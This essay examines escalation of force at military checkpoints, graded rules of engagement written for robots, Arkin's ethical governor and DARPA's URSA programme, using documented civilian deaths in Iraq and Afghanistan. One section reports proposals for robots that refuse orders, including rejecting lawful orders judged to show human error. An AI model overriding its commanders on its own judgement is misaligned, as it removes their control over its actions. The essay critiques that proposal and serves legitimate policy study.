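# Escalation of force by human-robot teams: graded engagement rules, human supervision and accountability

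## Escalation of force and the teams that use it

Escalation of force is a procedure that soldiers and armed guards use when they cannot tell whether someone is a threat. It starts with non-lethal warnings, such as a shout or a flashing light, and may rise to deadly force. Each step is called a rung. Sentries use the procedure on cars that do not slow down for a checkpoint, convoy crews on drivers who come too close, and warship crews on small boats. The hope is that harmless people will stop at a lower rung, so that anyone who keeps coming is more likely to mean harm. The term does not cover the growth of a conflict between states, which is called wider escalation.

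Robots can now perform some of the steps in an escalation of force. A drone can watch the road, a loudspeaker on an unmanned vehicle can give the order to halt, and a gun on a remote mount can fire. The rules on when to use force date from when a person carried out every step.

### Rules of engagement, hostile acts and hostile intent

Rules of engagement are orders from the chain of command that set out when, how and against whom a force may fight. They are based only partly on law. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter of a 2020 US Army legal handbook, explains that a government may restrict the use of a lawful weapon or attacks on a lawful target because it worries about world opinion, or because it does not want to provoke an opponent into firing in self-defence. The rules are therefore often tighter than the law, and they change with the place and the mission.

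In US practice, rules of engagement never remove a commander's right and duty to defend the unit. That right begins with a finding of either a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force already under way against US forces or against people and property they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. Shooting at a checkpoint is a hostile act, but driving at it fast is harder to judge, because the driver may have hostile intent or may only be in a hurry.

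Soldiers can see a hostile act, but they have to infer hostile intent from behaviour, and the American definition gives them considerable discretion. "Imminent" does "not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and personnel at any level may make the judgement, based on the facts known to them at the time. A guard who kills a harmless driver after an honest and reasonable mistake may therefore not have broken any rule.

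Once soldiers have identified a hostile act or hostile intent, they may use all necessary means to respond. They should try to calm the situation if time and circumstances permit, but the American rules do not require it. They may use more force than they face, so long as its nature, duration and scope do not exceed what a decisive response requires. The escalation steps therefore serve mainly to help soldiers judge intent, and a guard who has already judged it hostile has no duty to go through the remaining steps.

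### Where the law calls for steps

Escalation of force does not impose a general duty to warn before shooting. In armed conflict, soldiers need not warn enemy fighters they have identified, so a sniper who recognises an enemy machine-gunner may fire without calling out first. When the proper US authority declares a force hostile, troops may attack its members on sight, and the basis for shooting moves, in the words of *Rules of Engagement*, "from conduct to status". The only exceptions are members who are surrendering or are too wounded or sick to fight.

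The steps matter when troops cannot rely on a person's status to decide whether to shoot, either because nobody has identified the person or because the troops, like many peacekeepers, may shoot only in self-defence. They matter most in law enforcement, where deadly force is a last resort. The United Nations' 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials permit intentional killing only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life", and they call for a clear warning first unless the warning would put someone in danger. Soldiers sometimes do police work, and the Pentagon has separate standing rules for troops who enforce the law on its bases or support civil authorities at home.

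A checkpoint in an occupied city does not fit any of this neatly. The guards are in an armed conflict, but nearly everyone who drives up is a civilian, and the rare attacker tries to look like one.

### The rungs in American doctrine

US forces have no single escalation-of-force procedure. Each service keeps its own, and the Marine Corps and the Navy use the term "force continuum". The Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force and Coast Guard share a manual, the Air Land Sea Space Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for the Employment of Nonlethal Weapons* (2025), which divides the ground into zones, as the Navy does. In the assessment zone, the outermost, guards detect and identify whatever approaches. In the warning zone, they make contact and must decide whether each arrival is a threat. They should make that decision before anyone reaches the threat zone,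 the innermost, because there they must be ready to stop an attacker by any means they have.

The first steps work at long range. Guards can use an acoustic hailing device (a directional loudspeaker that in some versions holds recorded phrases in several languages) or a dazzling laser that briefly impairs sight. They need take no further action against anyone who heeds these. The next steps are warning munitions, which burst with a flash and a bang at 100, 200 or 300 metres, and equipment that stops vehicles, such as spike strips and nets. In the manual's scenario for defending a base, the guards then go on to "nonlethal munitions and/or warning shots or lethal munitions", as their rules allow, in no fixed order. An Army traffic-control handbook of April 2006 set a clearer sequence for live fire, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints*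 (2011): warning shots in the air or near the threat, then shots at the tyres and engine, and finally shots at the driver.

Escalation of force sometimes works as designed. In 2017 an Iranian patrol boat came within 150 yards of the USS Thunderbolt in the Persian Gulf. The American crew hailed it by radio, fired flares and sounded the siren, but got no answer. They then fired warning shots from a machine gun, and the boat turned away. A naval crew can be expected to know what flares and a siren mean, but the procedure can fail when people with no hostile intent miss the signals or cannot obey them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found one such case in leaked military logs. On 6 September 2008 an old man with cataracts drove a pickup truck towards a US convoy in northern Iraq. He apparently did not see the soldiers wave and show their weapons. He understood their warning shots and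 braked, but the brakes were bad and the truck kept rolling, and the soldiers shot him dead.

That case helps explain a tension in the 2025 manual. The Air Land Sea Space Application Center lists "expanding decision time and space" among the benefits of non-lethal weapons, along with the chance to judge intent from further away. On the next page it cautions that using them "may not even lower risk of escalation" or of unintended deaths. Both claims can be true. A warning at 300 metres buys time if the driver notices it, understands it as an order to stop, and is able to obey. Otherwise, the guard learns nothing about the driver's purpose but sees him seem to ignore a warning, and the next step is harsher. Under the manual, troops must never use non-lethal force unless they are able and willing to follow it with lethal force.

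### Hurricane Point

At about half past three on the afternoon of 14 June 2005, a maroon Opel carrying eleven civilians drove towards a US Marine position in Ramadi, west of Baghdad. According to the military log quoted by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, the driver ignored hand and arm signals and did not slow down. At roughly 100 metres, the Marines fired into the front grille. The car kept coming at 40 to 45 miles an hour, so they fired at the driver, and it stopped directly in front of the orange cones. Seven of the civilians were killed, including two children, and two more were wounded. No Americans were injured. Iraq Body Count's *Five in car at checkpoint in Ramadi*, an entry in a public register of civilian deaths, is the source for the place name and puts the shooting at Hurricane Point. It lists five dead, based on same-day news agency reports.

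The claim that the guards did everything right is less well supported than the killing itself. It comes from The Sociable, a technology news site, whose writer concluded that the incident "seems to have been carried out by the book". The story of the incident came from the leaked logs, though a reader could easily attribute it to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, because the article was about a DARPA project. DARPA's call for proposals, as reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks NEED proposals*, concerns robots that could help tell threats from bystanders without raising tension, and does not mention Ramadi.

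Judging by the log, "by the book" is about half right. The Marines went from signalling to firing at the grille and then at the driver, which is the order in the handbook that the Army issued ten months later. But the log mentions no horn, light or flare, and its author seems to count the shots into the grille as the warning shots, so the Marines may have combined two steps into one. They had little time for more, since a car travelling at 45 miles an hour covers 100 metres in five seconds.

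The log's author also suggested why so many people died. The family had put the children on the floor of the car, and the bullets aimed at the grille probably passed through low down. If so, fire at the grille, the rung meant to spare the people in the car, caused many of the deaths.

Whether soldiers followed their rules of engagement is a separate question from whether they escalated force properly. The American Civil Liberties Union obtained an Army investigation file, indexed in its *Documents received from the Department of the Army*, about another Iraqi car that a patrol stopped with arm signals, a shot in the air and shots into the grille. The patrol left without looking inside, and a second patrol found the driver with a bullet wound to the head. The investigating officer's typed finding was that the conduct fell within the rules of engagement, but a handwritten statement on the same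 page reads, "Proper escalation of force not used."

Nobody has a reliable official total for such deaths in Iraq. In the first year of the war the US military kept no statistics on the civilians it killed and, according to Human Rights Watch (2003), called an accurate count "impossible". The best substitute is the leaked logs, in which the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 13,963 incidents at checkpoints or around convoys between 2004 and 2009. Most ended without harm, but 832 people died, including 681 civilians and 120 insurgents. The others were Iraqi soldiers and police. Using the same logs, Channel 4 (2010) also counted 2,218 wounded civilians.

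These are the soldiers' own reports, and they may omit some deaths, as the case of the patrol that drove off suggests. The ratio of nearly six civilians to one insurgent also leaves out any attackers whom the checkpoints deterred. It is still a poor record for a procedure meant to distinguish civilians from insurgents. Civilian deaths rose from 22 in 2004 to nearly 300 in 2005, about 25 a month. They averaged about seven a month from May 2006, just after the new handbook came out, to the end of 2009. Better procedure may explain part of the fall, but the war also changed a great deal in those years, and the counts do not show how much each contributed.

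### A car, a checkpoint and fifteen seconds

In a hypothetical case, guards at a checkpoint first see a car when it is 370 metres away. It is travelling at 55 miles an hour (24.6 metres a second) and does not slow down, so it will reach them in about 15 seconds. Similarly, The Sociable reports that the military's own checkpoint diagram gives guards less than 15 seconds to decide on deadly force. The guards do not know who is driving. For a vehicle that fails to stop at a gate, the Air Land Sea Space Application Center lists four kinds of driver to consider: terrorist, criminal, inattentive or lost, and impatient. The list does not include drivers with poor eyesight, such as the old man with cataracts.

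Suppose the guards have five steps available: a voice warning, a warning light, a warning shot, a shot at the engine and a shot at the driver. If the time is divided evenly, each step gets three seconds, during which the car travels 74 metres. In that time the guards have to act, the driver has to notice and respond, and the guards have to see whether he has responded.

| Rung | Seconds since first sight | Distance left |
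|---|---|---|
| Voice warning | 0 | 370 m |
| Warning light | 3 | 296 m |
| Warning shot | 6 | 222 m |
| Shot at the engine | 9 | 148 m |
| Shot at the driver | 12 | 74 m |

The driver needs time as well. If he takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road, decelerating at 7 metres per second squared, he travels 37 metres before he starts braking and another 43 before he stops, 80 metres in all. If he realises at 100 metres that the shots are meant for him, he will start braking at 63 metres and stop 20 metres short of the checkpoint. But the guards see no change in speed and fire at him at 74 metres, when he has already decided to obey but has not yet started braking.

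Non-lethal equipment is of limited help at this speed. The manual's vehicle lightweight arresting device, a portable net, can stop a small vehicle travelling at up to 30 miles an hour, but this car is going much faster. A heavier barrier, which guards put in place beforehand, takes about two seconds to spring up, and the car covers 49 metres in that time. Seeing the car earlier, or assessing it faster and more accurately, would help most, and sensors and software are supposed to make both possible.

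### Human-robot teams

A human-robot team is a group of people and robots with a shared task, in which at least one robot can sense, warn or use force and at least one person has authority over it. The supervisor is the person who approves the robot's actions or can stop them. The commander is the person who sent the team and set its rules, and may be far away.

Simple versions of such teams are already part of ordinary doctrine. In the base-defence scenario from the Air Land Sea Space Application Center, guards fly small drones to look for threats beyond the perimeter, and they bring down intruding drones with nets fired from a grenade launcher on a remotely operated mount. Ukrainian units have sent ground robots armed with machine guns against Russian positions while operators steer and fire from cover. Sentry guns are an older example, and along the Gaza fence Israel installed turrets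 with machine guns that soldiers aim and fire from a control room. In all of these cases a person normally decides to shoot, and the robot mainly keeps that person out of range.

Much of the pressure to shoot at 74 metres at the checkpoint comes from the guards' fear that the car will kill them, and a robot at the barrier cannot be killed. It can also warn drivers from further up the road than a soldier would want to stand. But DARPA's researchers, quoted in The Sociable, regard even a spoken hail as escalatory, because it changes how people behave and makes harmless people look suspicious. A robot that hails more people, and hails them sooner, could make this happen more often.

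A machine with a human in the loop uses force only after its supervisor approves, while one with a human on the loop uses force unless the supervisor stops it. If the supervisor at the checkpoint has not decided by the twelfth second and says nothing, the robot holds its fire under the first arrangement and shoots the driver under the second. Holding fire lets the car reach the barrier, whoever is driving.

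## Writing graded rules that a machine can apply

Autonomous engagement rules are rules of engagement written so that a machine can apply them itself. They specify which escalation steps the machine may take without asking a human. One such rule is an instruction to play a recorded halt order to any car that passes the 370-metre mark at more than 30 miles an hour, even if the robot can only move and play sound. An order to "respond gradually" does not qualify, because the guard who receives it has to decide what it means.

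### Targeting software and weapons control orders

Engagement rules are separate from the weapon, so a commander can tighten them overnight without altering it. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, defines lethal autonomous weapons by their capability, as systems that select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. Engagement rules set out what such a system is permitted to do at a particular place and time.

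Graded rules also differ from targeting software. According to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a think-tank paper, such software compares what the sensors pick up with a library of approved targets, and the weapon attacks only what is in the library. One American design that worked this way, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, could search 62 square miles for hidden missile launchers. The Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders feared it would hit the wrong things. A library helps when appearance is enough to identify a target, since a missile launcher is a military target whatever its crew is doing. At a checkpoint, a bomber and a commuter may drive the same model of car, so the guards have to go by what the driver does over several seconds.

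Air defence uses weapons control orders, which are simpler than graded rules and sometimes confused with them. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything they have not identified as friendly. Each order sets one permission for everything in the sky until the commander changes it, and includes no sequence of steps, such as hailing first and waiting for an answer. That suits the Patriot and Aegis systems, which, as CNAS notes, have automatic modes for raids too large for human operators to handle. But a checkpoint robot given only a weapons control order would have no option between ignoring a car and shooting it.

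### What each rung needs

A soldier told to "warn him, then fire" fills in many details without noticing. For a machine, someone has to write down five things for each step in the escalation.

Each level of force needs an entry condition that sensors can measure, such as "has not slowed by at least 8 miles an hour within two seconds of the warning" rather than "ignores the warning". It also needs a condition for stepping back down, which human soldiers rarely need in writing because they can see that a car has stopped.

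Each rung also needs a minimum wait to give the person time to respond. The driver in the checkpoint example takes 1.5 seconds to react, then slows by about 8 miles an hour in the next half second of hard braking, which is enough for a radar to register. The shortest useful wait is therefore about two seconds, assuming the driver understands the signal at once.

The rule for each rung also needs to specify whether the robot itself, the supervisor or only the commander may order it. *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), a US Army War College paper, proposes "graduated autonomy", in which controls become stricter as a weapon system becomes more autonomous. The same idea works rung by rung within a single robot, which might hail drivers on its own but need a person's approval to shoot.

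The last item is a default for when something breaks. Pentagon policy, as CNAS quotes it, requires that a weapon end an engagement it cannot complete in the time its operators intended, or "seek additional human operator input". If the radio is down, a robot can only end the engagement. Bell would permit limited autonomous responses without communications, but only under strict conditions programmed beforehand. A camera failure needs a different default from a radio failure. A robot that cannot reach its supervisor can safely keep flashing a light as long as it can see the car, but without a camera it cannot detect whether the car has already stopped.

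### The checkpoint as a set of rules

The table below applies the points above to the car approaching at 55 miles an hour. The example is invented, not taken from any army's doctrine, and assumes a human in the loop for the two highest levels of force.

| Rung | Distance (time) | Enter when | Step down when | Minimum wait | Authority | If sensors or radio fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice and signs | 370 to 250 m (4.9 s) | Car is above 30 mph | Car falls below 30 mph | 3 s | Robot | Keep hailing, alert guards |
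| Warning light | 250 to 150 m (4.1 s) | No braking 3 s after first hail | Car is braking | 3 s | Robot | Radio: keep light on. Sensors: return to voice |
| Warning shot or vehicle net | 150 to 80 m (2.8 s) | No braking 3 s after light | Car is braking | 2 s | Supervisor | Do not fire, alert guards |
| Disabling or deadly force | Inside 80 m (3.3 s) | No braking 2 s after warning shot, and supervisor judges intent hostile | Car is braking or has stopped | Check speed before every shot | Supervisor, within commander's limits | Hold fire |

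The line is set at 80 metres because the car needs that distance to stop, including the driver's reaction time. A driver who understands the order any later will reach the barrier even if he does his best to obey. The net on the third rung is for slower vehicles. This car is too fast for it, so the robot would have to ask for the warning shot.

Even these rules can kill someone who is obeying. The driver who understands the warning shot only at 100 metres would stop in time, but he crosses the 80-metre line before he starts to brake. If the supervisor approves at once, the robot shoots him. Moving the last rung in to 50 metres would give the sensors time to detect his braking, but it would leave only two seconds to stop an attacker. Whoever sets the distance has to decide in advance how much risk the guards should bear for the sake of drivers who are slow to understand.

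### Rules that can only escalate

If the rules leave out the step-down column and distance alone decides the rung, a driver can obey the robot and still end up stopped in the zone for deadly force, because his car keeps getting closer to the barrier while he brakes. A driver who reacts promptly to a warning shot at 150 metres starts braking at 113 metres, crosses the 80-metre line at about 27 miles an hour and stops at 70 metres.

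If entry to a rung depends only on a distance that never grows, the rung in force can rise or stay level but cannot fall. Rules based on elapsed time have the same defect. Adding "and the car is not braking" to the entry condition prevents the next step up while the car is braking, but it does not cancel a step already taken. Cancelling a step requires a separate test, which the robot must repeat up to the moment of firing.

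An attacker might exploit this by braking until the robot steps down and then accelerating. In this example, the trick delays him. At 27 miles an hour on the 80-metre line, he is 6.7 seconds from the barrier. If he then accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, he reaches it in 4.3 seconds, a second more than if he had never slowed. The guards lose little by stepping down, provided that when the car speeds up again, the robot returns to the rung it left rather than starting again with a voice warning.

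### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known attempt to build rules of engagement into a robot, with funding from the US Army Research Office. His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" that limits what a robot may do. The central part is the ethical governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. The governor sits between the robot's control software and its weapons.

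1. The control software proposes to fire, and the governor intercepts the command.
2. The governor turns sensor data, maps and mission limits into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It checks whether the robot is certain enough of what the target is. People set the threshold before the mission.
4. It tests every prohibition, whether from the laws of war or from the mission's rules of engagement. One that applies is enough to block the shot.
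5. It looks for an obligation, meaning a mission rule that requires force, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If it finds none, it blocks the shot even though nothing forbids it.
6. If the target passes both tests, the governor searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination likely to do least harm to civilians and buildings. It still blocks the shot if the harm would be too great for the importance of the target.

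A lethal action therefore goes ahead only if every prohibition is false and at least one obligation is true. The requirement for an obligation is unusual. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that "permissibility alone is inadequate", because a written obligation shows who authorised force and against what. This requirement suits a mission against enemy convoys better than a checkpoint. American self-defence rules permit a guard to shoot a driver he judges hostile but do not require him to, so he can wait another half second. A robot obliged to fire at any car that has not braked by 80 metres could not choose to wait, although an operator could still stop it.

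The governor also checks only the highest level of force and has no graded steps below it. If it blocks a shot, the robot resumes its mission or plans another action. It does not give a warning instead and wait to see what happens.

A second component, the responsibility advisor, checks the operator's identity and training date before a mission and offers only missions that a commander has approved. It then presents each obligation in plain text, with news reports of similar cases, followed by any prohibitions that have changed since the operator trained. The operator must accept them one at a time and then type his or her name.

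The design also allows overrides in both directions. A single operator can immediately stop the robot from firing. Making it fire against the governor's decision requires two people with separate codes, and the system reports the act to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that leaving out this second override might be wiser, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing".

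Their logic combines the governor's decision with the override using an exclusive-or, so an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the governor permits fire on the car at 79 metres and the supervisor presses stop. The car then brakes, and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, it now turns that refusal into permission to fire. The two-key requirement should catch this, but only if the software checks for both keys whenever either input changes. A stop button that could only forbid fire would avoid the problem.

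Arkin's team built prototypes in MissionLab, a simulator for planning robot missions. In one test, based on a real event in 2006, a simulated drone detected enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because striking cultural property is prohibited. In another test, the target was a convoy near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor selected a place to drop the bomb that spared both buildings, though people in the taxi might still have died. The responsibility advisor was only partly complete, and in its feasibility test an experimenter played an untrained user in two scenarios.

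These tests showed that the software applied its rules correctly when the simulator gave it correct facts. The team assumed that robots would one day be able to tell fighters from civilians reliably, and set out to show how a robot could use that ability. None of the scenarios included an unidentified driver who might or might not have seen a light.

### Encoding rules of engagement since then

Step-down conditions are exceptions, and more recent work offers better ways of writing them. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives each rule a trigger, a response and a series of "hedge clauses", and the last clause that applies takes priority. A checkpoint rule in that style might read, "When the car crosses the 80-metre line, ask for permission to fire, unless it is braking, in which case hold fire, unless it speeds up again, in which case ask for permission."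 A lawyer or a sergeant could check that rule without knowing how to program.

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes laws for robots in defeasible deontic logic, which represents what is permitted, obligatory or forbidden (deontic) and lets a stronger rule override a weaker one (defeasible). At the checkpoint, rule 1 could be "inside 80 metres ⇒ permitted to fire" and rule 2 "inside 80 metres and braking ⇒ obliged not to fire", with rule 2 ranked above rule 1. Learning that the car is braking then cancels the permission, which could not happen in ordinary logic, where a new fact never removes a conclusion. The rules' author can also add further exceptions without rewriting rule 1.

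A third approach gives the rules to a language model in words. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) includes ten rules of engagement for a checkpoint, each with a priority level, and uses them to constrain and evaluate a language model's decisions. The model must attempt de-escalation before force, and if intent is ambiguous it must fall back on "defensive monitoring". These restrictions are sensible, but they do not form an escalation ladder because none of them contains a distance or a waiting time. Some would also stall the system at a real checkpoint. One limits it to observing and reporting if it suspects that non-combatants are present, and at a checkpoint they nearly always are. Another requires it to identify an unknown vehicle before escalating. If a hail counts as escalation, the robot is not allowed to hail the vehicle,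 which is the simplest way to find out who is coming.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) focuses more on authority. It proposes that machines run rules of engagement, the commander's intent and each mission plan as legal clauses that a legal officer has reviewed. For some kinds of engagement, force would need an "allow" verdict from a separate legal interlock for each designated officer, so that one compromised component could not authorise it alone. This resembles Arkin's two keys, but Arkin reserved them for breaking the rules. The interlocks apply the commander's judgement at machine speed, so the officers presumably do most of their judging beforehand. The worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and the proposal leaves lethal weapons to a later paper.

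Military practice seems to be at an earlier stage. In December 2025, Bell was still recommending that the American government adapt existing rules of engagement to autonomous weapons.

### "Necessary" and "proportionate"

Better notation does not help if nobody can define the terms in the rules. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, raises the main objection, which is that whether a target is military or civilian and whether harm is proportionate are "fundamentally difficult to assess" and therefore hard to turn into constraints.

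"Necessary" and "proportionate" are vague, and they are also hard to measure. Whether force is necessary depends on what would have happened without it, and no sensor can measure whether a driver would have stopped after one more flash of a warning light. "Proportionate" has two meanings. In self-defence, it concerns how much force a decisive response requires. In the law on attacks, it means weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, although the two have no common unit.

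Arkin's prototype reduced proportionality to a grid of five levels of military necessity and four levels of collateral damage. At level 2 of necessity, the governor accepted low damage but not medium. At level 5 it accepted any level of damage, whereas under the law civilian harm counts however important the target is. The team labelled the grid's values hypothetical. Whoever chose the values for a real grid would be making the moral judgement.

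In an interview with the robotics website Robohub, Arkin said the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". That is true of hospitals and cemeteries, which can be marked on a map, but much less true of a driver's purpose.

A machine does not need to apply the whole law. Rules of engagement are often tighter than the law even for human soldiers, and a commander could forbid a robot to fire at any car that is slowing or has a passenger, even where a soldier could lawfully shoot. If the machine's rules let it fire only in cases where the law also allows it, the machine can stay within the law without having to interpret "necessary".

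The American CAPTOR mine, fielded in 1979, is one precedent at sea for a narrow rule applied by a machine. It released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine, and it did not respond to surface ships. CNAS rates the risk of a mistaken attack as extremely low, partly because there was nothing civilian underwater to hit.

A checkpoint has no such surroundings. Adding conditions makes a rule narrower on paper, but may not exclude the people it should exclude. The old man with cataracts in northern Iraq would have met several conditions, because he was approaching, had missed the signals and had not stopped. The reply therefore works well for the lower rungs, where a mistake does little harm, and for outright prohibitions, which can only reduce the shooting. For the last rung, it works only if the conditions include a good estimate of the probability of hostile intent. The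 language-model rules have the same gap, since they forbid lethal force unless sensor evidence has "confirmed" hostile intent but do not define what would confirm it.

### Robots that refuse orders

A machine that can check its own actions against rules can also check the orders it receives. Arkin and colleagues ask whether a lethal robot may, or even must, refuse an unethical order, and answer with "an unequivocal yes", because soldiers too are bound to obey only lawful orders. In a survey that Arkin reported to the Army, 59 per cent of respondents agreed that an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse. The typical respondent was a young, educated Western man who liked robots, so the figure is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

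Grimal and Pollard (2021), in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, point out that countries differ on when soldiers may disobey orders. An American soldier may disobey only if the ordered act is clearly unlawful, while German practice also requires an order to respect human dignity and serve a military purpose. Their "robot rules of engagement" would have a future machine pass every order through several independent checks, each deciding a single question. The machine would keep reassessing proportionality and verifying the target. It would also look for human failings behind the order, such as revenge or self-preservation, and reject a lawful order that showed signs of human error.

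That last test would cause trouble at a checkpoint, where guards are allowed to shoot largely so that they can protect themselves. A robot that refused every order given out of fear would deny them a right that American rules expressly protect. Grimal and Pollard compare their proposal to the anti-stall system that corrects a pilot's mistake, and they acknowledge in a footnote that a faulty anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet in 2019. They also assume future machines whose decision-making is good enough to count, on its face, as "conscious".

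A more modest version, which needs no such machine, lets the robot refuse an order to escalate when the written conditions are not met, but never an order to stop. The language-model rules for a checkpoint come close to this by providing that an operator's instructions cannot override the rules of engagement. The robot needs only a speed reading to refuse to fire on a braking car, but to refuse an order to shoot a man who is still coming because he cannot see the light, it would need some idea of why he has not stopped.

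## Judging hostile intent by machine

A robot's sensors can measure a car's speed and distance, but the robot has to infer the driver's intent, as human guards do, from how the car moves and how the driver responds to a warning. This inference can be wrong because innocent drivers often behave just as an attacker would.

Soldiers at checkpoints in Iraq and Afghanistan met many such drivers. *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, draws on interviews with about 50 soldiers, veterans, journalists and other experts. Interviewees described drivers who did not stop because they were rushing a pregnant woman to hospital, were on the phone, were driving without their glasses or were drunk. One Army officer said that nine times out of ten, people who came too close "just weren't paying attention". An Army lawyer said that when a car keeps speeding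 after a warning shot, soldiers assume the driver has seen the shot, knows the rules and is breaking them on purpose. But a driver with the radio on may not have heard the shot, a newcomer may not know the rules, and a driver with bad brakes cannot obey them.

Fear makes behaviour even harder to read. People who wake to find soldiers breaking down the door may shout, fight or run. In March 2010, troops searching for a Taliban commander in Wardak Province, Afghanistan, called in three languages for everyone to come outside. They found one man still indoors and killed him because, according to a Pentagon press release, they thought he showed hostile intent. He turned out to be elderly. Distance causes errors too, and a drone views people from the same angle as a helicopter. The same Army lawyer told the clinic that soldiers on the ground might recognise a man digging at night as a farmer working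 on a ditch, while a helicopter crew might think he was burying a bomb.

### The American rule and its critics

The Harvard clinic argues that the American definition of hostile intent makes these judgements worse, partly because it is too subjective. The standing rules of 2005 list no signs of hostile intent and do not explain how troops should weigh what they see. A Marine lawyer told the clinic, "You know it when you see it." Brigadier General Richard Gross, the senior lawyer for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that hostile intent was "going to look different to everybody".

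The clinic also objects that "imminent", the key word in the definition, has no outer limit. The only guidance in the rules is that it does not necessarily mean immediate, a qualification that the four earlier versions did not include. The Army lawyer who described the man digging remarked that, read literally, "it almost goes to infinity". NATO, by contrast, requires a threat to be "manifest, instant and overwhelming". The clinic urged the Pentagon to narrow the definition and add detailed guidance, but the Army's legal handbook still had the same wording in 2020.

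The same 2005 document contains an alternative, in its rules for troops who guard bases or support civil authorities at home. Under those rules, a person may be an imminent threat if he is capable of killing or seriously injuring someone and shows that he intends to. This test would not help much at a checkpoint, because any car can kill and the guards would still have to judge the driver's intent. Narrowing "imminent" would not help much either when the car is seconds away. It would make more difference in the case of the man digging by the road, who poses no instant danger even if he is burying a bomb.

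There are also reasons to leave soldiers room for judgement. No list could cover everything a guard might notice, such as a driver waving in panic or a car that comes through every morning. If attackers learned what was on the list, they could avoid showing those signs. A soldier who had to check every item before defending himself might act too late. The clinic accepts that some subjectivity is inherent in judging intent, and says it does not want to weaken the right of self-defence.

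The record in Afghanistan supports better guidance more clearly than a new definition of hostile intent. The United Nations mission there counted 205 civilians killed in escalation-of-force incidents from 2008 to 2013. The toll was usually about 40 a year, but it fell to 14 in 2012, when the international force issued new procedures. It rose to 31 in 2013, and Afghan forces caused most of those deaths. The counts are not adjusted for the number of troops or how often they went out, so they cannot show how much the procedures achieved. But the definition of hostile intent stayed the same throughout, and the public parts of the commanders' directives did not mention it. If guidance saved lives, it did so by telling soldiers how to act while they were still unsure of a person's intent.

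A programmer cannot implement "you know it when you see it" as a standard. Someone has to choose which signs of hostile intent the machine should detect and how much each one counts, or choose the examples from which it learns them. Using a machine would therefore force the military to define hostile intent as explicitly as the clinic wants, although an explicit rule can still be wrong.

### URSA

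DARPA's Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) programme is the clearest attempt to build a machine that judges hostile intent. Four companies were working on its first phase in 2019, according to Nextgov's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?*. In Defense One's *Can AI and autonomous systems detect hostile intent?*, the programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, explained the idea using the example of a van speeding towards a checkpoint. Soldiers cannot tell from outside whether the van is full of explosives or children, so they put out a stop sign, then send up a flare or fire a warning shot, and learn something from each response. Missing one sign, or even several, does not make the van a target, but eventually the driver has "failed a number of tests".

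URSA was meant to do the same thing with drones anywhere in a city. Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* gives DARPA's own example:

1. A fixed sensor near an overseas base detects someone crossing a junction towards the base, away from the usual footpaths.
2. A drone with a loudspeaker delivers a warning, and the person runs into a building.
3. Someone comes out of another door at the far end. URSA confirms that it is the same person and sends a second drone.
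4. The second drone finds the person heading for a restricted area again. It sets off a flash-bang at a safe distance to get his attention, then gives a sterner warning.
5. A third drone flies in front of him and shines a harmless laser dot on him. He keeps walking in the same direction and at the same gait.
6. URSA alerts a human supervisor and summarises what it saw, what warnings it gave and how he responded.

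The flash-bang is the best part of this design because it makes the man less likely to miss the second warning. His response to the first warning is harder to interpret. Root's example of what a drone might say was advice to go to the nearest building, so a man who ran indoors after hearing that would be obeying.

Root acknowledged that people who stay outside after a warning may have a good reason, or may be deaf. He said that suspects who get angry under interrogation are often innocent, so a person who throws a rock at a drone may only be having a bad day. He said the project might end up "terrorizing the population", and he was not convinced that it would work.

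DARPA brought in ethics advisers before it hired any of the companies. One of them, Paul Scharre, told Defense One that he was comfortable with automation that presents facts to people but less comfortable with automation that makes judgements (*Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project*). Root planned to let the machines work alone while suspicion was low and to involve a person more closely as it rose.

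*Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines* (Holland Michel, 2023) recounts how the advisers changed the system a good deal. DARPA at first wanted URSA to work out a person's intent by itself, but dropped that feature at the advisers' urging. The software could call someone a "person of interest" but never a "threat", in the hope that soldiers would not jump to conclusions. Brian Williams, who led the advisers, also gave the legal reason that no court had held that a machine could designate someone a threat, though he acknowledged that none had ruled it out. DARPA had also imagined a device on a soldier's wrist, but the advisers thought a soldier under fire would have no time to question it. The companies instead built a system for a dedicated operator well behind the front.

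These changes removed the feature that would have tested whether a machine can judge hostile intent, but URSA still had to make some judgements. It had to decide that someone walking off the usual footpaths should get a warning, and that someone who had ignored several warnings should be brought to the supervisor's attention. The supervisor then had to interpret all the responses together.

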